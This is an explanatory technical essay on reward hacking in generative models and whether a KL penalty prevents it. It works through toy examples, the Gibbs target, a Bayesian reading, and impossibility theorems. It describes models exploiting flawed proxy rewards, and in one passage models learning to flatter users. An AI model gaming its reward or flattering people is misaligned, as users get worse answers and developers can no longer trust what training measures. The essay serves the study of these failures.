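# Can a KL penalty prevent reward hacking and preserve diversity in generative models?

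## Reward optimisation, the KL penalty and two meanings of reward hacking

Generative models, such as chatbots and image generators, usually go through two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate a large collection of text or pictures. Its developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust it so that its outputs score higher on some measure of quality. This measure is nearly always imperfect. If training pushes hard enough on it, the model can produce bad outputs that score well, or give one high-scoring output repeatedly. Researchers have called both outcomes reward hacking. To prevent them, developers usually add a KL penalty, which subtracts from the score an amount that grows as the model moves away from its version before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers disagree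 about whether the penalty works, partly because "reward hacking" can mean either outcome.

### Models, rewards and a four-output example

A generative model defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, with some fresh randomness at each step, so one prompt can lead to many different pictures. Giving either kind of model the same prompt twice draws two samples from the same distribution.

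The base model is the model before reward optimisation. Papers also call it the reference model or the reference policy; in reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the outputs. The base model may already have been fine-tuned after pretraining on internet text. For example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from a language model they had already trained on human-written summaries of Reddit posts.

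An output's true reward is how well it gives people what they want. Nobody can measure that for the millions of samples that training needs, so developers substitute a proxy reward. The proxy is often a neural network. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked paid labellers to pick the best of four texts, trained a network to predict their choices, and used the network's output as the score. For mathematics or programming, the proxy can be an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with the known answer, which researchers call a verifiable reward. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the "proxy gap" as an output's true reward minus its proxy reward. They argue that automatic checks have this gap too, because a check on the final answer gives the same mark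 to a sound derivation and a lucky guess.

The gap can exist before any optimisation starts. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation task, the researchers agreed with the hired labellers on 46% of four-way comparisons and with one another on about 60%. Random guessing would have given 25%. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the labellers liked this. One explanation the researchers considered is that some labellers looked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

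A toy case makes the terms concrete. Suppose a prompt has only four possible outputs.

| Output | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.01 | 3 | 0 |

A and B are good answers, and C is a bad answer that the proxy scores correctly. D is the exploit, a worthless answer that the proxy scores three times as high as a good one. The base model's expected true reward is 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. Its expected proxy reward is 0.73 because the model occasionally produces D.

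This proxy correlates well with the true reward on the base model's own outputs, at about 0.81. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a score that correlates positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, reasoning that designers choose a score with ordinary behaviour in mind. In one of their test cases, a traffic simulator, the score is average vehicle speed and the true goal is short commutes. The two go together under normal human driving. But reinforcement learning on average speed produced self-driving cars that blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Human drivers almost never do this, so their driving did not reveal that the score would fail there. D is the toy case's equivalent of the blocked on-ramp, and the correlation stays high because the base model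 produces D with a probability of only one in a hundred.

### KL divergence and the penalised objective

Write π₀ for the base model and π for the trained model. For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the trained model from the base model is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. In words: draw outputs from the trained model, take for each the logarithm of how many times likelier training has made it, and average. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

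Order matters. The version above, with the trained model first, is the reverse KL, and it is the one that most training methods penalise. The forward KL puts the base model first:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) ln( π₀(y) / π(y) ).

If a trained model always produces D, its reverse KL has one nonzero term, 1 × ln(1/0.01) = ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Its forward KL is infinite because the base model gives A, B and C positive probability and the trained model gives them none. Reverse KL can therefore stay finite even when the trained model drops outputs altogether. It also grows slowly with the rarity of the output the model settles on. If D were ten times rarer under the base model, the reverse KL would be only 2.3 nats higher.

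The table below compares four models that training might produce. Entropy, −Σ π(y) ln π(y), measures how widely a model spreads probability over its outputs. It is zero when the model always gives the same output and highest when all outputs are equally likely.

| Trained model | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Entropy (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged base model | 0.73 | 0.70 | 1.07 | 0 |
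| Always A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.69 |
| All four equally likely | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.65 |
| Always D | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 4.61 |

Training with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = expected proxy reward − β KL(π‖π₀).

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the base model. At β = 0 only the proxy reward counts, and a very large β keeps the model close to the base model. Always producing D scores 3 − 4.61β and the unchanged base model scores 0.73, so this pure exploit scores higher when β is below about 0.49. For any positive β, the Gibbs target scores higher than both because it maximises the penalised reward exactly. It multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

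In practice developers apply the penalty to each sample. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the score r(x, y) of output y for prompt x with r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), which averages to the objective above. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could finish at quite different distances from the base model. In some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2% per update when the model was too far from the base model and lowering it when the model was too close. So "a KL penalty" can mean either a fixed β or a β that is adjusted to keep the divergence near a target. In their tests on positive sentiment, the further they let the model move from the base model, the higher it scored and the less natural its text became.

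### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty was first used in generative modelling to improve melodies. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a recurrent neural network that predicted the next note of a melody but produced tunes that lacked overall structure. They wanted to reward it for following rules of music theory, but did not think the rules fully described a good tune. So they kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised a second copy for diverging from it as it learned from the rules. They borrowed the method from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller seeks reward while staying close to a prior way of acting. They also tested it on molecules written as strings of characters.

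The simplest way to keep a model near its data is to add the base model's log probability to the reward, but the optimum is then deterministic, and the model always produces the single best sequence. Jaques and colleagues derive a KL penalty that also subtracts the trained model's own log probability. This amounts to a bonus for entropy, so the optimum is no longer deterministic. They wanted the penalty to retain what the network had learned from data, because the rewards were imperfect, and to keep its samples varied.

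Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early large language model. They used it as an entropy bonus and to keep the model within the range where the learned reward was valid. In their style tasks, labellers judged only whether a text was, say, positive in tone, so the penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues stated the two purposes that matter for the rest of the debate. They used the penalty to deter the model from "collapsing to a single mode", where a mode is a distinct region of similar outputs, and to keep outputs from straying too far from those the reward model saw in training.

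Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, added the KL penalty when they trained the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion on a reward learned from human ratings. They were concerned that the model might overfit the reward and lose too much of the original's "skill". Earlier fine-tuning on such rewards had often produced over-saturated or unrealistic pictures. The probability of a finished picture has no closed formula, since many denoising paths can lead to it. Fan and colleagues therefore penalised the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps, and proved that this sum is never smaller than the divergence between the finished images. They also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and used forward KL for the supervised version.

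How far can one term do both jobs? *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out the relevant identity:

−KL(π‖π₀) = entropy of π + Σ π(y) ln π₀(y).

The first part on the right is the entropy bonus. The second part favours outputs that are already likely under the base model, and alone it would be highest for a model that always produced A. Their sum is highest when the model matches the base model exactly. The penalty therefore protects resemblance to the base model, and protects variety only as far as that resemblance requires. In the second table, a model that spreads evenly over all four outputs has a divergence of 0.65 nats and one that always produces A has a divergence of 0.69, so the divergence alone barely distinguishes the most varied model from one with no variety.

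### Proxy exploitation and diversity collapse

In work on language models, reward hacking usually means proxy exploitation, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. The survey by Wang and colleagues uses the term this way and lists "reward overoptimization" and "specification gaming" among its near-synonyms. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking more precisely as what occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, which excludes scores that never tracked the goal, such as the negative of the true reward. A mediocre result does not count as hacking unless it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) adopts the same definition.

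Laidlaw and colleagues also measured the effect in a language model, using a large reward model in place of the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base model scored 16.37 on the large reward model. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty they tried raised it only slightly, to 16.81. The large reward model is not human judgement, though, and the researchers found that it too could be hacked under enough optimisation.

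In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) use "reward hacking" in a different sense, to mean diversity collapse. They write that it "refers to the model only producing a very small subset of samples". In one example, the base model's six pictures of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn differ in pose and background. After reward training, the six pictures score highly but look much alike. Jena and colleagues attribute the collapse to maximising expected reward, not to flawed rewards. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same explanation and describes the KL term as a counter-pressure that developers must tune carefully.

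Image researchers do not use the term "reward hacking" consistently. Jena and colleagues elsewhere include "overly saturated textures", a fault of quality, in their description of it, and they quote the paper on DRaFT, the training method they build on, which attributes reward hacking to deficiencies in the reward. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *DiverseGRPO*, report that image models become homogeneous late in reward training and call this mode collapse. Language-model researchers also tend to describe lost diversity as a collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write of "diversity collapse", and others write of entropy collapse.

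Loss of variety and proxy exploitation can each happen without the other. A model that always produces A has lost all its variety, but its true reward has risen from 0.70 to 1. This isn't proxy exploitation, because optimising a perfect reward could also have led to this result. A model that gives all four outputs equal probability has the most variety possible for this prompt, but it is a case of proxy exploitation because its proxy reward has risen from 0.73 to 1.25 while its true reward has fallen to 0.50. Only the model that always produces D shows both failures.

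Collapse without exploitation also occurs in real training. *ReToolSQL* (2026) reports a run in which a small language model, Gemma 4 E4B, learned to turn questions into database queries without a KL penalty. Its entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within the first 40 steps, while the share of queries that returned the right result levelled off and did not fall. This is a single run on a single task, but like the always-A model, it lost variety without its checked quality falling below the starting point. Exploitation can also occur without collapse. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists long-windedness among the common exploits, and a model that has learned to pad its answers can still pad them in many different ways.

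### Four views of the penalty

Jena and colleagues argue that reward hacking, in the sense of diversity collapse, is unavoidable when training maximises expected reward without restraint, however good the reward is. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats penalised training as updating the base model's probabilities in light of the reward. On this view, the penalty can prevent collapse because the optimum retains every output the base model could produce. A third view focuses on errors in the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that KL divergence penalises an output only by the logarithm of how much likelier training has made it, so a rare output with a sufficiently inflated score can still gain more reward than it loses to the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute low diversity to the penalised objective itself. Under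 common settings, such as a small β, its exact optimum tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region, so diversity can be low even when training succeeds.

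## The argument that reward hacking is unavoidable

Several papers offer proofs that reward hacking is unavoidable. They use the term differently, and their main theorems leave out the KL penalty, so whether the results apply to penalised training depends on what each paper assumes.

### Why maximising expected reward concentrates probability

Jena and colleagues prove the simplest of these results. They assume that training has no penalty and that the model can represent any probability distribution over outputs, ignoring the limits of a real network. The distribution with the highest expected reward then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output for the prompt.

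Expected reward, Σ π(y) r(y), is linear in the probabilities, so moving an amount ε of probability from output y to output y′ changes it by ε(r(y′) − r(y)), however much has already moved. If y′ scores higher than y, expected reward keeps rising at the same rate until y has no probability left. Expected reward is therefore highest when every output except the top scorer has probability zero. If several outputs tie for the top score, every mixture of them is optimal.

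Jena and colleagues reach the same result for continuous images. They use a Lagrange multiplier, a tool for maximising something under a constraint, to require that the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier must equal the highest reward, which forces the probability to zero wherever the reward is lower. The proof assumes nothing about the training algorithm and almost nothing about the reward, so they call reward hacking "an unavoidable artifact" of maximising expected reward. A real network may be unable to represent the optimal distribution, but they still saw severe collapse when they trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA.

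A corollary disposes of one proposed remedy. The researchers behind DRaFT had tried dropout: they switched off a random part of the reward network each time it scored an image, in some runs more than 95% of it. The images still collapsed. Jena and colleagues explain why. The random choice of what to switch off does not depend on the image, so one can average over it first:

r̃(y) = average of r(y) over all the random choices.

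This r̃ is an ordinary fixed reward, and training with dropout maximises its expected value, so the lemma applies to r̃ as it did to r. The same reasoning applies to any noise in the score that is independent of the output. But averaging can change which output scores highest. If an exploit scored 3 under one random choice in ten and 0 under the rest, its average would be 0.3, less than that of a good answer that always scored 1. So dropout might remove some exploits, even though it cannot prevent collapse.

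The four-output example separates reward hacking from diversity collapse. Without a penalty, all the probability goes to the exploit, D, and the true reward falls to zero. If D is removed, the two good answers, A and B, tie for the highest reward. Any split between them is then optimal, including always producing A, always producing B, and keeping the base model's ratio of five to two. All of these splits have a true reward of 1, the highest possible, and none involves an exploit. The lemma therefore permits collapse here without requiring it. In general, the lemma proves diversity collapse, but whether the winning output is also an exploit depends on the reward.

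How much the lemma matters in practice depends largely on whether outputs tie for the highest reward. Jena and colleagues assume that the reward is not flat at its maximum, which is reasonable for a neural network that outputs a real number, because two different pictures will almost never get exactly the same score. If B scored 0.999 instead of 1, the only optimum would be to produce A every time, although no user would care about the difference. But if a verifiable reward gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, all the correct answers tie, and the model can keep producing all of them and still maximize the reward.

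The lemma also does not apply when training includes a KL penalty. The penalty contains the logarithm of the model's probabilities, so the objective is no longer linear, and each equal increase in one output's probability adds more to the penalty than the one before.

### Why training can settle on one of several equally good outputs

If ties leave the model free to keep its variety, why does it so often lose it? In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu look for the answer in the path that training takes. They study a model that picks one outcome from a list, with probabilities given by a softmax (each outcome has an adjustable number, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number). Training raises expected reward by following its gradient in very small steps. Write pᵢ for the probability of outcome i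 and aᵢ for its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. They prove that

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

An outcome contributes to the gradient in proportion to how often the model produces it, so each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability. Two outcomes with the same reward have the same advantage. If that advantage is positive, the more common outcome gets the larger update and becomes even more common.

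In the four-output example with D deleted, A starts out 2.5 times as likely as B. When training has cut the probability of the bad answer C from 29% to 1%, A is about ten times as likely as B, and when C is down to 0.1%, A is about 29 times as likely. B's probability goes to zero in the limit, but more and more slowly, because the advantage that A and B share shrinks along with C. Gradient training can therefore eliminate a good answer even though dropping it does not improve the objective.

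Sinha and colleagues overstate the result in two places. Collapse depends on unequal rewards, although they argue that it does not. If every outcome earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would not change, so probability drifts between A and B only while the model still produces some worse output. Most real prompts meet this condition. They also write that the initial values of pᵢaᵢ determine which outcome wins, but this fails when rewards differ. With D back in the example, A starts with a push of 0.135 and D with 0.023, so A gains on D at first. Once C is nearly gone, the average proxy reward passes 1, A's advantage turns negative, and D wins.

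In that last case, the true reward rises from 0.70 to a peak of about 0.97 before falling to zero, and D's probability stays close to 1% throughout the rise. Anyone who checked samples along the way would have seen steady improvement. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in earlier reinforcement-learning experiments, some on Atari games, where true and proxy reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed.

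Sinha and colleagues tested their account on a grid with two end points of equal reward. The model could reach one by 35 paths and the other by 7. They trained it with GRPO, a common method that samples a group of outputs and compares each with the group's average, and added a bonus for entropy. The model found both end points early on, but by the end of training it went to the one with 35 paths nearly every time. They also trained language models on puzzles with many valid answers, this time with a KL penalty. Models trained with GRPO recovered 16% of the valid answers in a task on causal graphs, 32% in one on three-dimensional shapes and 9.5% in one on Boolean rules. They compared training methods with each other but not with the untrained model, so these figures don't measure how much training narrowed the range of answers.

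Their remedy divides each reward by the frequency of its outcome, which cancels the multiplier. The resulting distribution is proportional to reward, and recovery on the three puzzles rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. The method restores variety but doesn't stop the model from exploiting the proxy reward. In the four-output example, probabilities proportional to the proxy reward would be 20% for A, 20% for B and 60% for D, and the true reward would be 0.40, well below the base model's 0.70.

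A KL penalty changes the objective, so each reward r in Sinha and colleagues' equation has to be replaced with the penalised reward r − β ln(π/π₀). The drift then stops at the Gibbs target, where all the penalised rewards are equal. Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation as long as the objective remains expected return, which it does not under a KL penalty.

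### When no pair of outcomes can come out in the wrong order

Skalse and colleagues are concerned with proxy exploitation. They ask what a proxy reward would have to look like for it to be impossible to raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Their definition compares policies in pairs. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

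where J₁ and J₂ are the expected rewards under the two functions. If there is no such pair, the functions are unhackable. A tie under one function and a difference under the other does not count as hacking, which seems to leave room for simplified proxies that ignore some details.

They illustrate this with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on it than another while being worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

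The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and never cleans anything else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. Their proxy scores are 0.6 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Generative models are random in this way, since training adjusts probabilities rather than choosing from a list of fixed behaviours.

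The main theorem generalises the point. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough amount. A reward function is trivial on the set if all the policies there have the same expected reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a proxy and the true reward are both non-trivial on such a set, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies there exactly as the true reward does.

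For a single prompt, expected reward is linear in the output probabilities, so each reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest. If two functions have different directions, some small shift of probability raises one and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that shift are a hackable pair. If the directions are the same, the two functions rank all policies the same way. The proof is harder for tasks with many steps because expected reward is not linear in the probabilities of individual actions. Skalse and colleagues therefore describe each policy by its visit counts (how often it takes each action in each state), because expected reward is linear in those. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives another proof, which compares gradients directly, as part of a more general theory that also covers planning with an inaccurate model of the environment.

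The theorem still holds if bad policies are excluded. Skalse and colleagues show that it applies to the set of policies whose proxy reward is close to the maximum and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both contain open sets. Their proofs assume finitely many states and actions. A language model with a limit on output length meets that condition if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, but a model that generates images as continuous values does not.

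With a finite set of policies, a proxy reward can be unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues originally stated that every reward function has such a proxy if at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. The simplest counterexample to the original statement is a set of two policies, one of which scores higher under the true reward. A proxy must either rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent, the opposite way, which makes it hackable, or equally, which makes it trivial. With three policies whose visit counts are not on one line, a proxy can rank one pair equally and still distinguish others, and the theorem holds.

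The corrected theorem offers little reassurance in practice. In a later post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse explains that the theorem holds because one can change the true reward very slightly and get a proxy that is almost the same on the chosen policies. To write down such a proxy, a designer would already need to know the true reward almost exactly.

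### The theorem inside a KL ball

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. A KL penalty looks like a way to limit the set. The models whose KL divergence from the base model is at most some number k form a KL ball. Does the theorem still hold if training can choose only from this ball?

The ball contains an open set for any k above zero. The divergence is zero at the base model and changes continuously with the probabilities, so every distribution close enough to the base model is inside the ball. (This assumes that the base model gives every output some probability, as a softmax does. If it doesn't, the same argument applies to the outputs it can produce.) Unless the proxy is trivial or equivalent to the true reward there, it therefore ranks some pair of models inside the ball in the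 wrong order. Skalse's post doesn't mention KL, but it lists policies "sufficiently close to a given base policy" among those the theorem covers.

The four-output example shows how little room a misranked pair needs, and how little its existence settles.

| Model | Reverse KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Base model with 0.01 of probability moved from A to D | 0.004 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
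| Model with the highest proxy reward within 0.004 nats | 0.004 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The model in the middle row scores higher than the base model on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the pair is hackable within a tiny ball. But a training run that maximized the proxy at that distance would end at the bottom row, where the true reward is higher than the base model's. The true reward rises because it correlates positively with the proxy on the base model's outputs. The best way to gain a little proxy reward is mostly to produce A and B more often and C less often, while increasing D only slightly. At larger distances D can dominate, and the theorem does not specify the distance at which this begins.

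Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that their definition is arguably too strict because it treats all misranked pairs alike, including those that training would be very unlikely to come across. For example, if a dishwashing robot could solve climate change, that behaviour would earn low proxy reward and very high true reward. This would make the proxy hackable, even though the robot would be very unlikely to discover the behaviour while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

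Checking whether training ends below the base model in true reward requires comparing only two policies, the trained policy and the one it started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition to such a pair, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for a repaired proxy. Here, "unhackable" means only that the optimal policy does not score higher than the reference on the proxy while earning less true reward. The paper proves that its repaired proxy meets this condition. The general impossibility theorem does not apply, because it requires a policy set that contains an open set, and a set of two policies does not.

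### Which assumption makes hacking an equilibrium

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) use five axioms and a model from economics to argue that reward hacking is unavoidable. They treat the developer as an employer and the AI model as a worker who divides limited effort among several tasks. They adapt a result that Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991: if an employer pays for some tasks and cannot measure others, the worker shifts effort towards the paid tasks.

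1. The quality of an output has several dimensions, such as accuracy, clarity and format. Call their number N.
2. The evaluation reduces these to a signal with fewer dimensions, K.
3. The model's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The model has a limited budget of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. When a model can combine tools, the number of quality dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

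Those who argue that reward hacking is unavoidable conclude that an optimised model will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation does not cover, no matter which alignment method the developer uses.

Wang and Huang use the fifth axiom only for a second result, about models with many tools. If every pair of tools adds a dimension, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 20 give 210. So if a developer's spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers will shrink towards zero. This count weights every dimension equally, so it doesn't measure how much true reward depends on the uncovered ones. Wang and Huang predict from the count that the same base model should get worse on the qualities nobody evaluates as it is given more tools, but they leave testing this to future work.

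The argument seems to depend mainly on the second axiom, finite evaluation, but that axiom isn't enough to make reward hacking unavoidable. If the developer's true objective is a weighted sum of all N qualities, as Wang and Huang assume, an evaluation could report exactly that sum. The signal would be a single number, so K would be 1 and the axiom would hold, yet a model that maximised this number would divide its effort perfectly. Wang and Huang object that a model can optimise a single score in only one direction, which leaves every direction at right angles to it uncontrolled. With a perfect score, however, moving in those other directions doesn't change the true objective, so they don't need to be controlled.

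What carries the conclusion is a further premise outside the numbered list, which they call the Behavioral Regularity Assumption. It says that the model acts as if it gave each quality an effective weight:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers quality i,
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

Here wᵢ is how much the developer values the quality, rᵢ is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's own goals, drives the model's behaviour. Qualities outside the evaluation get no reward, so they always have the lowest weight relative to their true importance. Because the budget is limited, any extra effort on the covered qualities must be taken from other qualities. The proof needs both the uneven weighting and the limited budget, because there would be no shortfall if effort were unlimited or if the reward gave every quality its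 proper weight.

Suppose a model divides one unit of effort between presentation, which the evaluation covers, and accuracy, which it does not. The developer values the two equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If λ is 0.5 and the reward weight on presentation is 1, the effective weights are 1 for presentation and 0.5 for accuracy. The model then spends 80% of its effort on presentation instead of the ideal 50%, which gives a total quality of 1.34 instead of 1.41.

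The assumption is often realistic, because raters miss things and a reward learned from their choices will miss them too. Wang and Huang's framework also suggests the direction of the distortion. If raters find it hard to tell a pleasing falsehood from an unwelcome truth, the reward will overweight user satisfaction relative to accuracy, and the model will learn to flatter. They acknowledge that the distortion shrinks when the qualities are linked, since effort spent on reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence. So the result is best read as a conditional claim that the model will neglect something important to some degree if the reward omits it and effort on it competes with effort on what the reward includes.

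Even then, the neglect is relative to an ideal model. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to the base model, and Wang and Huang's proof has no base model. Suppose the model in the example had spent 10% of its effort on presentation and 90% on accuracy before reward training, for a total quality of 1.26. Training would have raised that to 1.34. By Wang and Huang's standard this model is reward hacking, although it has become better at what the developer wanted.

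## The argument that a KL penalty can prevent it

Without a penalty, the highest-scoring model in the four-output example always produces D, the exploit. A KL penalty changes which model scores highest. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual argument that the new model should be better because the proxy's scores stay accurate while the model stays close to where it started. We can work out how far this holds because there is an exact formula for the model that maximises the penalised objective.

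### Deriving the Gibbs target

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where r is the proxy reward. The first step is to move the reward inside the logarithm. Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

This would be a KL divergence if the terms in square brackets added up to one. They don't, so call their total Z and divide each of them by it:

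π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This distribution is the Gibbs target. Replacing the square bracket with Z π\*(y) and taking Z out of the logarithm gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term is the same for every model. The second is zero if the model matches the Gibbs target and negative otherwise. So the target is the only optimum, and any other model has a lower objective value, by β times its divergence from the target.

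In the example with β = 1, ln Z is 0.87. A model that always produces D has a divergence of 2.48 nats from the target, so the formula gives 0.87 − 2.48 = −1.61. The original definition also gives −1.61, which is a reward of 3 minus a penalty of 4.61.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the identity for any reward with an upper limit, which ensures that Z is finite. A real network can represent only some distributions, and Dymetman points out that, among these, the one that maximises J has the smallest reverse KL divergence from the target. Training with a KL penalty can therefore be seen as matching a target distribution that the developer never writes down.

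### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule updates a prior probability by multiplying it by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaling. The Gibbs target has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley) treats the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the target as the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution a model can represent. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) traces the equivalence to earlier work on control and notes that the same proof justifies variational inference in general.

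Korbak and colleagues illustrate the idea with offensive text. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and the Gibbs target is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A text with a 90% chance of being inoffensive keeps nine times as much of its base probability as one with a 10% chance. At β = 0.5 the probabilities are squared, as if two independent judges had both found the text inoffensive, and the ratio rises from 9 to 81. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes β similarly, with a strong penalty producing a modest update and a very weak one amounting to taking the reward as absolute truth.

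Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why penalised training can keep a model fluent and varied. Nothing in plain reward maximisation preserves second-best outputs, whereas a posterior keeps every output in the prior that the evidence has not made implausible. They think keeping a full distribution matters even if the reward is perfect, partly because it shows how uncertain the model is. They also argue that the method works because it matches a target distribution, not because it uses reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while penalised training gets results comparable to those of Generative Distributional Control, which matches a target using forward KL and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

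This is a good argument that a KL penalty can prevent diversity collapse, at least when the evidence doesn't outweigh the prior. It is a weaker argument that the penalty can prevent proxy exploitation, because Bayes' rule gives sensible answers only if the likelihoods are right, and here they come from the proxy. In the four-output example at β = 1, the "evidence" for D is 7.4 times as strong as the evidence for A, although D is worthless. *GARDO* (2025) points out for image models that if two outputs are equally likely under the base model and the proxy ranks the worse one higher, the target also ranks it higher. Korbak and colleagues say they took the reward model as given, and that models optimised against one can exploit its mistakes.

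### What different values of β do in the example

The table shows the exact Gibbs target for the four-output example at several penalty strengths. As before, A and B are the good answers and D is the exploit.

| β | A | B | C | D | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
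| 1 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 1.82 | 0.54 | 1.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.98 | 2.95 | 0.02 | 4.40 |

As β falls from very large values, the true reward rises to a peak of about 0.80 near β = 1.1, then drops. It falls below the base model's 0.70 once β is less than about 0.63. So the penalty prevents proxy exploitation over a wide range of β but fails below that range. The proxy reward keeps rising throughout the table as β falls, so it can't be used to find where the range ends.

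There is a good range of β because true and proxy reward are positively correlated under the base model. For the Gibbs target, the rate at which expected true reward changes as 1/β increases is exactly the covariance between true and proxy reward under the target. When β is very large, the target is almost the base model, so the covariance is positive and expected true reward must rise at first as β falls. As β falls further, D becomes more common and the covariance shrinks, reaching zero at β ≈ 1.1.

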